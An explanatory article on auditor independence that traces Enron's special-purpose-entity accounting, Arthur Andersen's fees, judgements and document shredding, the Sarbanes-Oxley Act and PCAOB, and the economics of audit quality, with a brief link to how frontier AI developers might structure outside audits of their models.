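# Auditor Independence: Enron, Arthur Andersen, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the PCAOB, and What They Imply for Audits of AI Models

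## What a company audit is and why the auditor must be independent

Auditor independence means that the accountants who check a company's published accounts have no interest in the company or tie to it that could bias their judgement. In the United States, it applies to the audit of every issuer, a company that sells shares or bonds to the public and must therefore hire an outside firm to audit its accounts. Companies on American stock exchanges have had to hire outside auditors for more than 90 years, according to the *Investor Bulletin* (2025) of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to oversee auditors, after the energy company Enron had collapsed and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that Enron later had to correct.

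### What the auditor does and signs

A company's managers prepare its accounts, which show what it owns and owes, what it earned, and where its cash came from and went. The outside auditor then tests the accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency that regulates issuers. Its investor guide, *All About Auditors* (2002), lists the usual methods as inspection of books and records, observation, inquiries and confirmations.

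Suppose a manufacturer reports that its customers owe it $50 million. The auditor cannot trace every invoice, so it picks a sample of customers, asks them in writing what they owe, and checks whether they later paid. It also asks whether management has allowed enough for customers who will never pay. That allowance is an estimate that no document can confirm, so the auditor has to judge whether the figure is reasonable or just convenient for management.

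An audit produces an opinion, the auditor's signed statement on whether the accounts present the company fairly. The PCAOB's *AS 3101* sets most of the form of a clean ("unqualified") opinion. The audit firm addresses it to the shareholders and the board of directors, and states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position and results under the applicable accounting rules. An error is material if it is large or important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. The firm signs in its own name and gives the year it began auditing the company. For most issuers, it must also describe any critical audit matters, which are material points that required especially difficult judgement, or state that it found none.

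An audit opinion provides less assurance than many readers suppose. The auditor offers "reasonable assurance", not certainty, that neither error nor fraud has materially distorted the accounts, and discloses that it examined the evidence "on a test basis". A clean opinion is also not a recommendation to buy the shares, since a badly run company can report its losses accurately. However, if the auditor has substantial doubt that the company can stay in business, it must add a paragraph saying so.

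The PCAOB's *AS 3105* and its companion standard set out three alternatives for when the accounts do not earn a clean opinion. A qualified opinion means that the accounts are fair except for a stated matter, an adverse opinion means that they are not fair, and a disclaimer means that the auditor cannot express an opinion. When an auditor threatens one of these, the company often changes the disputed figure before publishing to avoid it. Outsiders do not see that argument, so an investor who reads a clean opinion cannot tell whether the auditor pressed management hard and won or never pressed at all.

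Many larger companies also need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. This requirement dates from the Enron era and may apply to fewer companies in future. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026) describes a May 2026 SEC proposal to exempt most listed companies from it.

### Who relies on the opinion, and who pays for it

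Shareholders, prospective shareholders, banks deciding on a loan and businesses that deal with a company all read its accounts, but none of them can check the figures themselves. The SEC's *The Rulemaking Process* notes that managers have all the information they want, while investors have no direct access to it. If a company opened its ledgers to everyone, competitors would learn its secrets and thousands of investors would each have to repeat the same work. One audit firm therefore checks the accounts on behalf of them all, and its opinion is useful only if they trust it. The SEC has argued that investors who doubt the auditor's independence take little comfort from a clean opinion and tend not to invest in the company.

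Under the arrangement known as issuer-pays, the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor. The readers of the audit opinion benefit from it without paying for it, and the company may prefer a lenient auditor to a strict one.

The accounting profession's ethics code forbids making an audit fee depend on a clean opinion. The pressure to please the client comes from the prospect of next year's audit and from non-audit services, which are anything else the firm sells to the same client, such as consulting or tax advice. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes that code for accountants worldwide. Its *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) says that fees negotiated and paid by an audit client inherently create a threat to independence, but adds that users of accounts generally accept the practice. The profession's rules therefore manage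 the conflict but leave in place the arrangement that causes it.

American legislators saw the difficulty from the start. *The Concept of Independence in Accounting* (Cook, 1950), a speech to accountants by the vice chairman of the SEC, recounts the Senate hearings on the Securities Act of 1933, the law that first required independent accountants to certify companies' statements. General Carter, speaking for the profession, told Senator Barkley that public accountants audited the companies' own controllers. Barkley asked who audited the accountants, and Carter replied, "Our conscience." Barkley also doubted that accountants could ignore who paid them and suggested that government accountants do the work, but Carter answered that the government could not afford enough of them.

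The committee did not pursue the idea of government auditors. Seventeen years later, Cook still described the auditor as someone "hired and fired by management" yet required to keep any bias towards management out of his judgements.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Rule 2-01 of the SEC (2021) requires auditors to be independent both in fact, meaning free from actual bias, and in appearance, meaning free from ties that would lead a reasonable outsider to suspect bias. The SEC will not recognise an accountant as independent if the accountant is incapable of impartial judgement, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would believe the accountant to be incapable of it.

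The second test exists largely because the first is hard to apply. Accounting rules often leave a choice of method, and an auditor who approves the method that management wanted may have reached that conclusion honestly. By 1950, Cook reported, the SEC had disciplined accountants for lack of independence in only three cases, and in each it could prove their state of mind. In one, the accountants had given management a private report that differed materially from the public one. Few auditors leave such evidence. Cook worried most about influences that the accountant does not notice, which can bias even a person of complete integrity.

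So the rules forbid certain relationships outright, whether or not they influenced the auditor. This disqualifies some auditors whose ties would have made no difference. The SEC had once allowed accountants to hold shares in a client worth up to one per cent of their personal fortune, but by the time Cook spoke it had decided that any financial interest was too much. The rules also leave a gap, because an auditor with none of the forbidden ties can still defer to the client.

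### Five threats to independence

IESBA (2025) sorts the dangers into five kinds.

*Self-interest* is the threat that a financial or other stake will sway an auditor's judgement. An auditor who owns shares in the client has this problem, as does a surveyor who inspects a house for the buyer but collects a commission from the seller if the sale goes through.

*Self-review* happens when people check their own work, like an electrician who certifies wiring he installed. An accounting firm does the same if it installs a client's financial system and then reports on how well the system works.

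*Familiarity* comes from long or close acquaintance. A driving examiner would find it hard to fail a neighbour's daughter he has known since she was born. Similarly, an auditor who has dealt with the same finance staff for fifteen years may accept their explanations too readily.

*Advocacy* means taking the client's side. A referee who has just argued a club's case before the league should not officiate its next match. Auditors face this threat when they represent a client in a lawsuit or lobby for legislation on its behalf.

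*Intimidation* is pressure, real or perceived. A mechanic tests taxis for roadworthiness, and the fleet's owner warns him that if one more cab fails, he will take all the others to a different garage. An auditor faces similar pressure when a client threatens to dismiss the firm over a disagreement. IESBA also gives a less overt example, in which an accountant feels pressured to agree with a client who has more expertise in the matter.

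One arrangement can create several threats at once. The SEC uses a shorter list, asking whether a relationship gives the auditor and client a mutual or conflicting interest, has the auditor audit its own work, has the auditor act as the client's manager or employee, or makes the auditor the client's advocate. The list omits familiarity, which American law addresses separately by limiting how long a partner may lead the same audit.

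Under IESBA's code, an accountant who finds a serious threat to independence must remove its cause, reduce the threat with a safeguard such as an outside review, or turn down the work. An audit firm cannot remove the cause on its own when the threat comes from being paid by the company it audits. Someone must change who hires the auditor or oversee the auditor's work.

### Who does what

Management prepares the accounts and is responsible for them. Shareholders elect the directors, who supervise management. Since 2002, an audit committee of independent directors has appointed, paid and overseen a listed company's auditor. This puts some distance between the auditor and the executives whose figures it checks, although the fee still comes from the company. One of the audit firm's partners leads the work, and the firm signs the opinion.

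Two public bodies oversee them. The SEC regulates issuers, writes the main independence rules and oversees the PCAOB. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit issuers, sets the standards for their audits, inspects their work and disciplines them. The division of responsibility between the two is still changing. In May 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said the PCAOB did not need its own independence rules and could revise or rescind those it had adopted as a stopgap two decades earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). Hohl has also denied press reports that the SEC means to relax its own rules, according to Ho's *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*.

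### From Enron's collapse to the Act of July 2002

Enron was the seventh-largest American company by revenue in 2000. Its end came quickly, and a central step was a restatement, a company's correction of accounts it has already published. Anderson (2002), in *Enron*, a chronology from the Congressional Research Service, gives these dates among many others:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August 2001 | Jeffrey Skilling resigns as Enron's chief executive. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, then warns the chairman, Kenneth Lay, of accounting irregularities. |
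| 16 October 2001 | Enron reports its first loss in four years. |
| 31 October 2001 | Enron discloses a formal SEC investigation. |
| 8 November 2001 | Enron restates its earnings for 1997 to 2001. |
| 2 December 2001 | Enron files for bankruptcy. |
| 10 January 2002 | Arthur Andersen notifies the authorities of the destruction of Enron documents. |
| 17 January 2002 | Enron dismisses Andersen. |
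| 1 February 2002 | A committee of Enron's board releases its findings, the Powers Report. |
| 24 April 2002 | The House of Representatives passes an accounting reform bill by 334 votes to 90. |
| Mid-June 2002 | A jury convicts Andersen of obstruction of justice, a verdict that the Supreme Court overturned in 2005. |
| 20 June 2002 | The SEC proposes a new board to oversee auditors. |

In July 2002 the telephone company WorldCom also went bankrupt after an accounting fraud. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July, less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy.

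Congress had to decide who appoints and pays the auditor of a company's accounts, what else the auditor may sell to the same client, how long it may keep auditing that client, who inspects its work, and what happens to it when its audit fails. Anyone who sets up an independent audit faces the same questions.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same decisions because they too pay outsiders to examine something the public cannot inspect. In *Financial Assurance* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, called financial auditing an obvious reference point for AI and recorded proposals for oversight boards similar to the PCAOB.

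## How Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, gave Enron a clean opinion every year until the company collapsed. Some of the accounts it approved were wrong because, according to Andersen, Enron had hidden a fact the auditors needed. Others were wrong even though Andersen's own staff had helped design the transactions behind them.

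Most of the evidence comes from two investigations in 2002. Enron's board appointed a committee under William Powers, dean of the University of Texas law school, to examine the company's dealings with partnerships that its own employees ran. The committee's *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) drew on more than 430,000 pages of documents and interviews with more than 65 people. But the committee could not compel anyone to testify, and Andersen showed it only some of its working papers and did not let it interview the staff who knew the work. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which produced *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), had subpoena power and more than a million pages of documents. It focused mainly on the directors but also obtained many of Andersen's internal papers.

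### Special-purpose entities and the 3 per cent rule

In the late 1990s Enron was investing in power plants, pipelines and other projects that would earn little in their first years. Borrowing to fund them would have threatened the credit rating that its energy-trading business depended on, and issuing new shares would have reduced its earnings per share. Enron's managers therefore looked for ways to raise money without showing the debt.

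Enron relied heavily on special-purpose entities (SPEs). An SPE is a company, partnership or trust with a narrow task, such as owning one building. A company that controls another entity must normally consolidate it, which means adding that entity's assets, debts and losses to its own accounts. Under the rules of the time, a company could leave an SPE out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled the SPE, invested an amount equal to at least 3 per cent of the SPE's assets, and kept that money at risk throughout.

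Suppose a company wants to use a $100 million office building. An outside investor puts $3 million into a special-purpose entity (SPE), a bank lends it $97 million, and the SPE buys the building and leases it to the company. If the investor controls the SPE and could really lose the $3 million, the $97 million debt stays off the company's balance sheet, even though the company's rent repays it. If someone promises the investor its money back, the $3 million is no longer at risk, and the company must consolidate the SPE, which brings the debt onto its balance sheet.

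The SEC's staff regarded 3 per cent as a minimum and said the right level depended on the circumstances. Much of the guidance dealt with leases like this one, and companies later applied it to very different transactions. By October 2000 Enron held about $27 billion of its $60 billion in assets through affiliates outside its balance sheet, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Three experts on accounting and corporate governance told the senators that they knew of no other public company with such a high share of its assets off its balance sheet.

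### Chewco

Most of the later restatement came from a partnership called JEDI. Enron had formed it in 1993 with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Each put in $250 million, Enron in its own shares and CalPERS in cash. Because the two controlled JEDI jointly, Enron did not consolidate it.

In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to invest in a larger partnership, so it agreed to buy out CalPERS's stake in JEDI for $383 million. Enron needed a new independent partner to keep JEDI's debt off its books. Andrew Fastow, who ran Enron's finance group and became its chief financial officer, proposed to manage the new partner, Chewco. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose his role to shareholders, so Michael Kopper, who reported to Fastow, took his place.

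Enron and Kopper looked for outside investors and found none. By the end of December 1997 they had financed Chewco in this way, as Powers and colleagues reconstructed it:

- $240 million came from a Barclays Bank loan that Enron guaranteed.
- $132 million came from JEDI itself, as an advance.
- $11.5 million counted as equity, or about 3 per cent of the total.

Barclays also supplied $11.4 million of the equity. The contracts required Chewco's owners to pay the bank a "yield" instead of interest, so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan and Enron could treat it as an investment. This was fairly common in SPE financing at the time. Kopper invested about $125,000.

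Barclays then insisted on security for its $11.4 million. On 30 December JEDI wired $6.6 million in cash into reserve accounts pledged to the bank. The deposit protected that much of Barclays' money from loss, so at most $4.9 million of Chewco's equity was at risk, or about 1.3 per cent of its capital. Enron should have consolidated both Chewco and JEDI from the start.

Andersen reviewed the transaction at the time and billed Enron $80,000 for the work. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress in December 2001 that the auditors had known that a large bank supplied the $11.4 million but had not known about the cash collateral. Powers and colleagues could neither confirm nor disprove this. Andersen's working papers did show that the auditors knew of a $16.6 million payment from JEDI to Chewco. The $6.6 million in collateral came out of that payment, so the auditors may have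 come close to finding the reserve accounts that held it.

Another problem, in plain view, was how Enron accounted for the 12 million Enron shares that JEDI held. Accounting rules generally forbid a company to count a rise in the value of its own shares as income, but Enron and Andersen apparently worked out a formula in 1996 that let Enron do so through JEDI. Andersen's papers recorded $126 million of such gains in the first quarter of 2000 alone. When the shares fell a year later, Enron left out its portion of the loss, about $90 million. Enron's accountants said they made this decision after discussions with Andersen. The Powers committee could not see how the two treatments were consistent.

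### Rhythms and the Raptors

A hedge is a contract under which someone else bears the loss if an investment falls in value. Enron wanted one for its shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. It had paid $10 million for them in 1998, and by May 1999 they were worth about $300 million. Enron revalued such investments every quarter and had already reported the gain as earnings, but it could not sell the shares before the end of the year. Because the holding was so large and the company so volatile, an ordinary commercial hedge would have been impossible or far too expensive.

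Fastow offered to set up a partnership, LJM1, and run it while remaining Enron's chief financial officer. An SPE belonging to LJM1 would pay Enron if Rhythms' share price fell. But the SPE's main asset was Enron's own stock, which Enron had given it in exchange for a note, so Enron had not passed the risk to anyone. Enron still reported $95 million of after-tax income from the arrangement in 1999. The SPE also failed the 3 per cent test, and Berardino later admitted that Andersen had been wrong to conclude that it passed.

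In 2000 Enron repeated the idea on a larger scale with four SPEs known as the Raptors. The outside money came from LJM2, a second Fastow partnership, whose investors included banks, a state pension fund and a charitable foundation. The first Raptor used an SPE called Talon, and Powers and colleagues described its workings in detail:

1. LJM2 invested $30 million in cash, which was supposed to satisfy the 3 per cent rule.
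2. Enron contributed its own shares and rights to its shares, with a market value of about $537 million, and a $50 million promissory note. Talon gave Enron a note for $400 million and a stake in the entity.
3. Enron paid Talon $41 million for the right to sell it Enron shares at $57.50 each, when the market price was $68. The Powers committee could see little commercial sense in this except as a way to get money to LJM2.
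4. Talon paid $41 million to LJM2, which had now recovered its whole investment and a profit in less than four months. The accounts still treated its original $30 million as at risk.
5. Talon then began to write hedges, promising to pay Enron if certain investments lost value.

By the time the hedging began, Talon had little except Enron's own shares to pay Enron with. The directors had some warning of this. When the board's finance committee considered the plan in May 2000, Enron's corporate secretary noted that it "does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility". Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, told the committee that Andersen had spent considerable time on the structure and was comfortable with it.

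The hedges could work only while Enron's share price held up. In late 2000 and early 2001, the investments and Enron's shares both fell in value, and two of the Raptors could no longer cover what they owed. In March 2001, just before the quarter ended, Enron avoided a charge of more than $500 million by transferring contracts for more than $800 million of its own stock to the Raptors.

From July 2000 to September 2001, the Raptors kept almost $1 billion of investment losses out of Enron's reported earnings. Enron reported pre-tax earnings of $1.5 billion for those five quarters, before the cost of closing the Raptors. Without its income from the Raptors, it would have reported $429 million.

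### The charge in October and the restatement in November

Enron closed the Raptors in September 2001, and on 16 October it announced an after-tax charge of $544 million. It also disclosed a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity, which is a company's assets minus its debts. About $1 billion of the reduction corrected an accounting error. Enron had issued stock and stock contracts to the Raptors in return for notes, which are only promises to pay, and had counted the notes as an increase in equity. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Andersen had advocated this method before deciding that it broke the accounting rules.

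The restatement of 8 November dealt mainly with the older transactions. Enron's staff had gone back to the Chewco documents after press reports led the board to ask about them, and they showed Andersen the papers on the reserve accounts. Both concluded that Enron should have consolidated Chewco and JEDI since 1997 and LJM1's SPE since 1999. Powers and colleagues gave the effect of these corrections, in millions of dollars:

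| Year | Net income first reported | Cut in net income | Debt added | Cut in shareholders' equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 711 | 258 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 561 | 391 |
| 1999 | 893 | 248 | 685 | 710 |
| 2000 | 979 | 99 | 628 | 754 |

The restatement cut Enron's reported income over the four years by $508 million, or 19 per cent. Chewco and JEDI account for $405 million of that and for all of the added debt. The largest part of the restatement therefore depended on $6.6 million of collateral. If a genuine outside investor had put that sum at risk, Enron might have kept more than half a billion dollars of debt off its balance sheet without breaking the rules.

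### What Enron paid Andersen

Enron was one of Andersen's largest clients and paid it about $52 million in 2000, or $1 million a week. About $25 million was for the audit and about $27 million for other work, according to the proxy statement Enron sent to shareholders in the spring of 2001. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported the same figures, but its footnote cites a paper shown to Enron's audit committee in May 2000, which is too early to cover the whole year.

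Andersen also advised Enron on some of the transactions that it then had to audit. According to Enron's records, Andersen billed it $5.7 million between 1997 and 2001 for advice on the LJM and Chewco deals, in addition to the regular audit fee. Andersen billed about $1.3 million for work on the Raptors, and its accountants advised on them from their first design to their closure.

Andersen also did internal audit work for Enron. Internal auditors check a company's procedures for its management and directors, and the outside auditor normally considers how far to rely on their work. Enron called the combined service "an integrated audit". When the SEC revised its consulting rule in 2000, it left most work of this kind lawful.

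Enron's directors mostly saw the arrangement as an advantage. Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor who chaired the audit committee for more than ten years, thought it useful that Andersen was involved day to day and helped design the most complex deals. Only one director, Lord Wakeham, recalled worrying that the firm might be too close to management. Michael Sutton, a former chief accountant of the SEC, told the senators that an integrated audit was a "terrible idea".

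Enron also employed former Andersen staff. Causey was one, and Sherron Watkins, who later warned Enron's chairman about the accounts, was another. Andersen's auditors were often checking the work of former colleagues, an example of the familiarity threat.

### What Andersen's partners knew

Andersen's doubts about Enron went back at least to the 1997 audit. Its auditors proposed corrections that would have lowered Enron's income by $51 million. Enron declined to make them, and Andersen signed a clean opinion anyway, saying the amount was not material. Enron's reported net income that year was only $105 million. Berardino later defended the decision before Congress, saying the auditors had compared the $51 million with Enron's normal earnings, leaving out unusual charges that had depressed the 1997 figure, and found that it was less than 8 per cent. Enron made the corrections in its November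 2001 restatement.

In February 1999 David Duncan, the Andersen partner who led the Enron audit, briefed Enron's audit committee in London. Andersen gave the members a one-page table that rated several areas of Enron's accounting as high risk. On his own copy of the talking points Duncan wrote, "Obviously, we are on board with all of these, but many push limits". A lawyer for Thomas Bauer, another Andersen partner at the meeting, confirmed to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the auditors had told the directors this. Robert Jaedicke, the committee's chairman, did not remember the phrase, and testified that Andersen usually expressed comfort when the committee asked for its view. Andersen recommended no changes, and no director asked for a second opinion.

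Andersen was franker in private, and its annual reviews of client risk for 1999 and 2000 put Enron in the "Maximum" category. The partners' reasons included "Form over substance transactions". In May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, of Andersen's central team of accounting experts, the Professional Standards Group, wrote to Duncan about Fastow's plan to run LJM1. Neuhausen called it a terrible idea from a business point of view and asked why any director would approve it. Duncan replied that he could not agree more, but instead of rejecting the plan he told Fastow that Andersen would require the approval of Enron's chief executive and board. The board approved it with little debate the following month, at a special meeting held by telephone.

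Fourteen senior partners met on 5 February 2001 to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. Michael Jones, an Andersen partner, summarised the discussion in an email to Duncan and Bauer the next day. The partners had discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, the sums that LJM kept off Enron's balance sheet, and whether Andersen had tested the transactions enough to understand their substance. They had also discussed Enron's practice of booking estimated future profits on its contracts, which Jones called "intelligent gambling".

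The partners also discussed Andersen's fees from Enron. Jones recorded that these could foreseeably reach $100 million a year, and that this did not trouble those present as long as the nature of the services was not a problem. They decided to keep Enron because they believed they had the right people and procedures to manage the risk, and the email does not prove that they kept it for the fees. But they treated Enron's accounting largely as a risk for Andersen to manage, and did not take their concerns to the directors. A week later Duncan told the audit committee that Andersen had reviewed the adequacy of the disclosures about related-party transactions and would issue a clean opinion.

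Carl Bass, another member of the Professional Standards Group, had objected to several of Enron's accounting treatments. In February 2001 Berardino visited Enron's headquarters, and in March, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Bass from overseeing Enron matters. An internal reviewer protects an audit only if the client has no say in who the reviewer is. Enron's directors told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that they had not known about the visit or the removal.

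The directors had made little effort to find out. None of the audit committee members that Senate staff interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen, and Jaedicke rarely spoke to the auditors outside formal meetings. Each year the committee asked Andersen whether it was independent and accepted the answer. Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management. He said he had not, and that auditors who did "would not last very long".

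### The shredding, the trial and the end of the firm

Like other firms, Andersen had a policy on which audit papers to keep. Staff had to preserve the final record of their work and dispose of drafts and other papers they did not need. On 12 October 2001, as Enron's problems mounted, Andersen lawyer Nancy Temple emailed the firm's staff to remind them of the policy.

Enron announced on 22 October that the SEC had asked it for information. The next day Duncan called an urgent meeting of his managers on the Enron audit about complying with the policy, and Andersen's staff began shredding paper and deleting computer files on a large scale. Temple told them to stop on 9 November, after the SEC had served Andersen with a subpoena. The firm later disclosed the destruction voluntarily and blamed Duncan.

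*Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2002) is the record of a congressional hearing held in January 2002. Duncan had told investigators he understood the October email as an instruction from the firm's lawyers to clean up the Enron files, but at the hearing he invoked his right not to incriminate himself. Temple had told investigators she meant to make sure staff kept proper records of their main conclusions. She conceded that the policy also required staff to destroy other papers. James Greenwood, the subcommittee's chairman, said that scores of people had taken part in the destruction and that investigators had not found one who objected.

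The Justice Department indicted the firm itself in March 2002. Duncan pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution, though he later withdrew his plea. In June the jury convicted Andersen of corruptly persuading its employees to destroy documents to keep them from an official proceeding. Clients had been leaving for months, and Andersen stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August. The firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, almost ceased to exist.

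In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions were flawed. The statute applied to anyone who "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuades another person to withhold or destroy documents. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that this required consciousness of wrongdoing, but the trial judge had told the jurors they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. The instructions also let the jurors convict without connecting the destruction to any particular proceeding that Andersen had in mind.

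The Court did not decide whether a properly instructed jury would have acquitted the firm, and the government did not try the case again. By then the firm no longer had an audit practice, which influenced later decisions about how to punish large audit firms. Neither the verdict nor the reversal concerned the quality of the Enron audits.

### How far Andersen was to blame

Andersen rejected the Powers committee's findings on the day they became public. Its spokesman, Charlie Leonard, called them self-serving and said that Enron's board had handpicked the authors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. He repeated that Enron had withheld vital information about Chewco and said the committee had rebuffed Andersen's offers of information. Morrison's *Rush to Judgment* (2004) defended the firm more broadly, arguing that the government and the press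 had condemned it before anyone had properly established its guilt.

The complaint about the committee has some merit. Herbert Winokur, one of its three members, had chaired Enron's finance committee when it approved the Raptors. He took no part in judging the board but joined in the findings about Andersen. The committee also took its accounting advice from Deloitte & Touche, a competitor of Andersen. The two sides contradict each other about access, since Powers and colleagues wrote that Andersen had declined to speak to them about Chewco. The senators, who blamed Enron's directors severely and had no stake in protecting them, made many of the same criticisms of Andersen based on its own emails and risk reviews.

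Andersen's defence is strongest on Chewco. An Enron officer and Kopper signed the letter that provided for the reserve accounts, and several people at Enron told the Powers committee that colleagues had discussed the collateral openly, but there is no evidence that anyone showed Andersen the letter before the autumn of 2001. When Enron produced the documents, Andersen quickly concluded that the accounting was wrong and gave Enron formal notice of possible illegal acts. Fastow and Kopper also hid a good deal from Enron's own board. By his own account, Fastow had earned $45 million from the two LJM partnerships, far more than the directors expected, and he had secretly let other employees invest in one of the deals.

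The accounting rules also contributed to the failure. They let a company keep an SPE's debt off its balance sheet when outsiders had supplied as little as 3 per cent of the capital, and they gave no clear test of who controlled a partnership. Even with hindsight, Powers and colleagues found no clear answer to whether having its own finance chief run the LJM partnerships meant that Enron should have consolidated them. An auditor could therefore approve some of Enron's structures in good faith and still leave investors with a misleading picture.

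Neither defence applies to the Raptors. Andersen's accountants helped to design them, so they knew that the hedges depended on Enron's own stock, and the rule against reporting gains on a company's own shares was long established. It is less certain how much Andersen knew about the terms that repaid LJM2 before hedging began, which were partly unwritten. Enron's accountants said Andersen also approved how Enron recorded the additional stock in March 2001, but Andersen apparently disputed this. Andersen had enough information to question the Rhythms hedge, the income from JEDI's Enron shares and Enron's refusal to make certain corrections in 1997, but it accepted all three.

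The documents do not show why the partners accepted them. They may have feared losing the fees, or come to believe in structures that their own firm had helped build. The Supreme Court's decision supports Morrison's view that the prosecution was unfair to Andersen, but it gives no reason to think better of these accounting judgements.

Independence rules would not have exposed the Chewco collateral if Enron was determined to hide it. The auditors would have needed better evidence, such as written confirmation from Barclays of every side agreement and pledged account. Independence is more relevant to the Raptors, because Andersen knew how the hedges worked and had charged Enron for helping to create them.

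## Choosing who appoints and pays the auditor

Andersen's partners knew enough to challenge Enron's hedges, but they might have lost the client if they had. Any auditor that management can dismiss takes a similar risk by challenging management. Whoever sets up an audit therefore has to decide who will hire the auditor and who will pay the fee.

### What an honest report puts at risk

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo analysed the incentive in two 1981 papers. She defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, counts this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field.

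Suppose 100 companies have serious errors in their accounts. An auditor who discovers 60 of the errors and reports half of those has an audit quality of 30 per cent. Better training might raise discoveries to 80 and reports to 40. If the auditor instead kept discovering 60 but reported 90 per cent of them, investors would hear of 54. Discovery depends mainly on skill and effort, while reporting depends on independence. By its own account, Andersen failed at discovery with Chewco, but with the Raptors it failed to report what it knew.

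Honest reporting can cost an auditor money because an existing client is worth more than a new one. An audit firm spends heavily in its first year with a client on learning how the company works. A competitor would have to repeat that work, so the firm can later charge somewhat more than its continuing costs. DeAngelo called these profits "client-specific quasi-rents". If management can end them by dismissing the auditor, the auditor has a reason not to report problems.

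The same profits explain why audit firms often bid below cost for a new client, a practice known as low-balling. Regulators worried that the discount compromised the auditor. DeAngelo disagreed, arguing that a firm cannot recover its first-year loss whatever it reports, so only future profits can influence it. Critics objected that nobody had measured how much auditors save by knowing a client, which leaves the size of those profits uncertain.

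A worked example gives a sense of scale. Suppose a client pays $52 million a year, as Enron did in 2000, and the audit firm keeps 20 per cent of it, or $10.4 million, as profit. The firm expects to keep the client for ten more years and discounts future profits at 10 per cent a year. In millions of dollars, the client is worth:

10.4 × (1 − 1.1⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 63.9

Now suppose management wants the firm to approve misleading accounts and will certainly dismiss it if it refuses. Refusing costs the firm $63.9 million. If the firm approves the accounts and is later exposed, it loses $1 billion in damages, penalties and departing clients, so approving them costs, on average, $1 billion multiplied by the chance of exposure. The firm therefore does better to refuse whenever that chance is above 6.4 per cent.

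The threshold moves a good deal when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same:

| Assumption changed | Chance of exposure above which refusing pays |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Fees are $100 million a year | 12.3% |
| A refusal loses the client only half the time | 3.2% |
| Exposure comes five years later | 10.3% |
| The loss when caught is $250 million | 25.6% |

### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

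Some American judges thought an auditor obviously had more to lose than to gain by hiding a client's fraud. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), investors in Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that had collapsed, accused its auditor of taking part in a fraud. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. Judge Frank Easterbrook, writing for the court, reasoned that a reputation for honesty is an accountant's greatest asset, and that two years of audit fees could not come close to what the firm would lose if people believed it would hide a client's fraud.

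The profession made the same argument. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms?*, Philip Laskawy, a former global chairman of Ernst & Young, accepted that large consulting fees might look like a conflict of interest. But he said partners would generally never approve something improper for a large fee, because their firm's reputation was too important.

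Some evidence supports this view. DeAngelo predicted that large audit firms would be more honest, because a firm caught dishonestly helping one client could lose business from all the others. Lennox (1999) tested this prediction in *Are large auditors more accurate than small auditors?*, allowing for differences between the clients of large and small firms. The large firms' reports were more accurate and gave better warning of financial distress. But investors can also sue large firms for more money, so these firms may have been trying to avoid lawsuits as much as to protect their reputations.

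After Enron, John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, took up the argument in *Understanding Enron*. He described auditors as gatekeepers, professionals who pledge their reputations to vouch for what companies tell investors. He argued that in the 1990s auditors came to have less to lose by failing in this role and more to gain by pleasing clients. In 1994 the Supreme Court ended private lawsuits against people who merely aid a securities fraud. The following year Congress made securities suits harder to bring and limited most auditors' damages to their share of the blame. Over the same period, audits became a way for the large firms to win consulting work.

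In the worked example, both changes push in the same direction. If the firm expects to lose only $250 million when caught, refusing doesn't make financial sense until the chance of exposure reaches one in four. Coffee also warned that Enron was too peculiar a case to prove by itself that corporate governance had failed in general.

Experience also suggests that an audit firm can survive much bad publicity. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) reports that Waste Management, another Andersen client, overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and that regulators found Andersen had helped to hide this. Enron still kept Andersen as its auditor. In a later example from consulting, described in Chicago Booth's *Do Audit Firms Care about Reputation?*, New York authorities banned Deloitte from some work over its conduct at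 the bank Standard Chartered, but the federal government did not bar the firm, one of its largest contractors.

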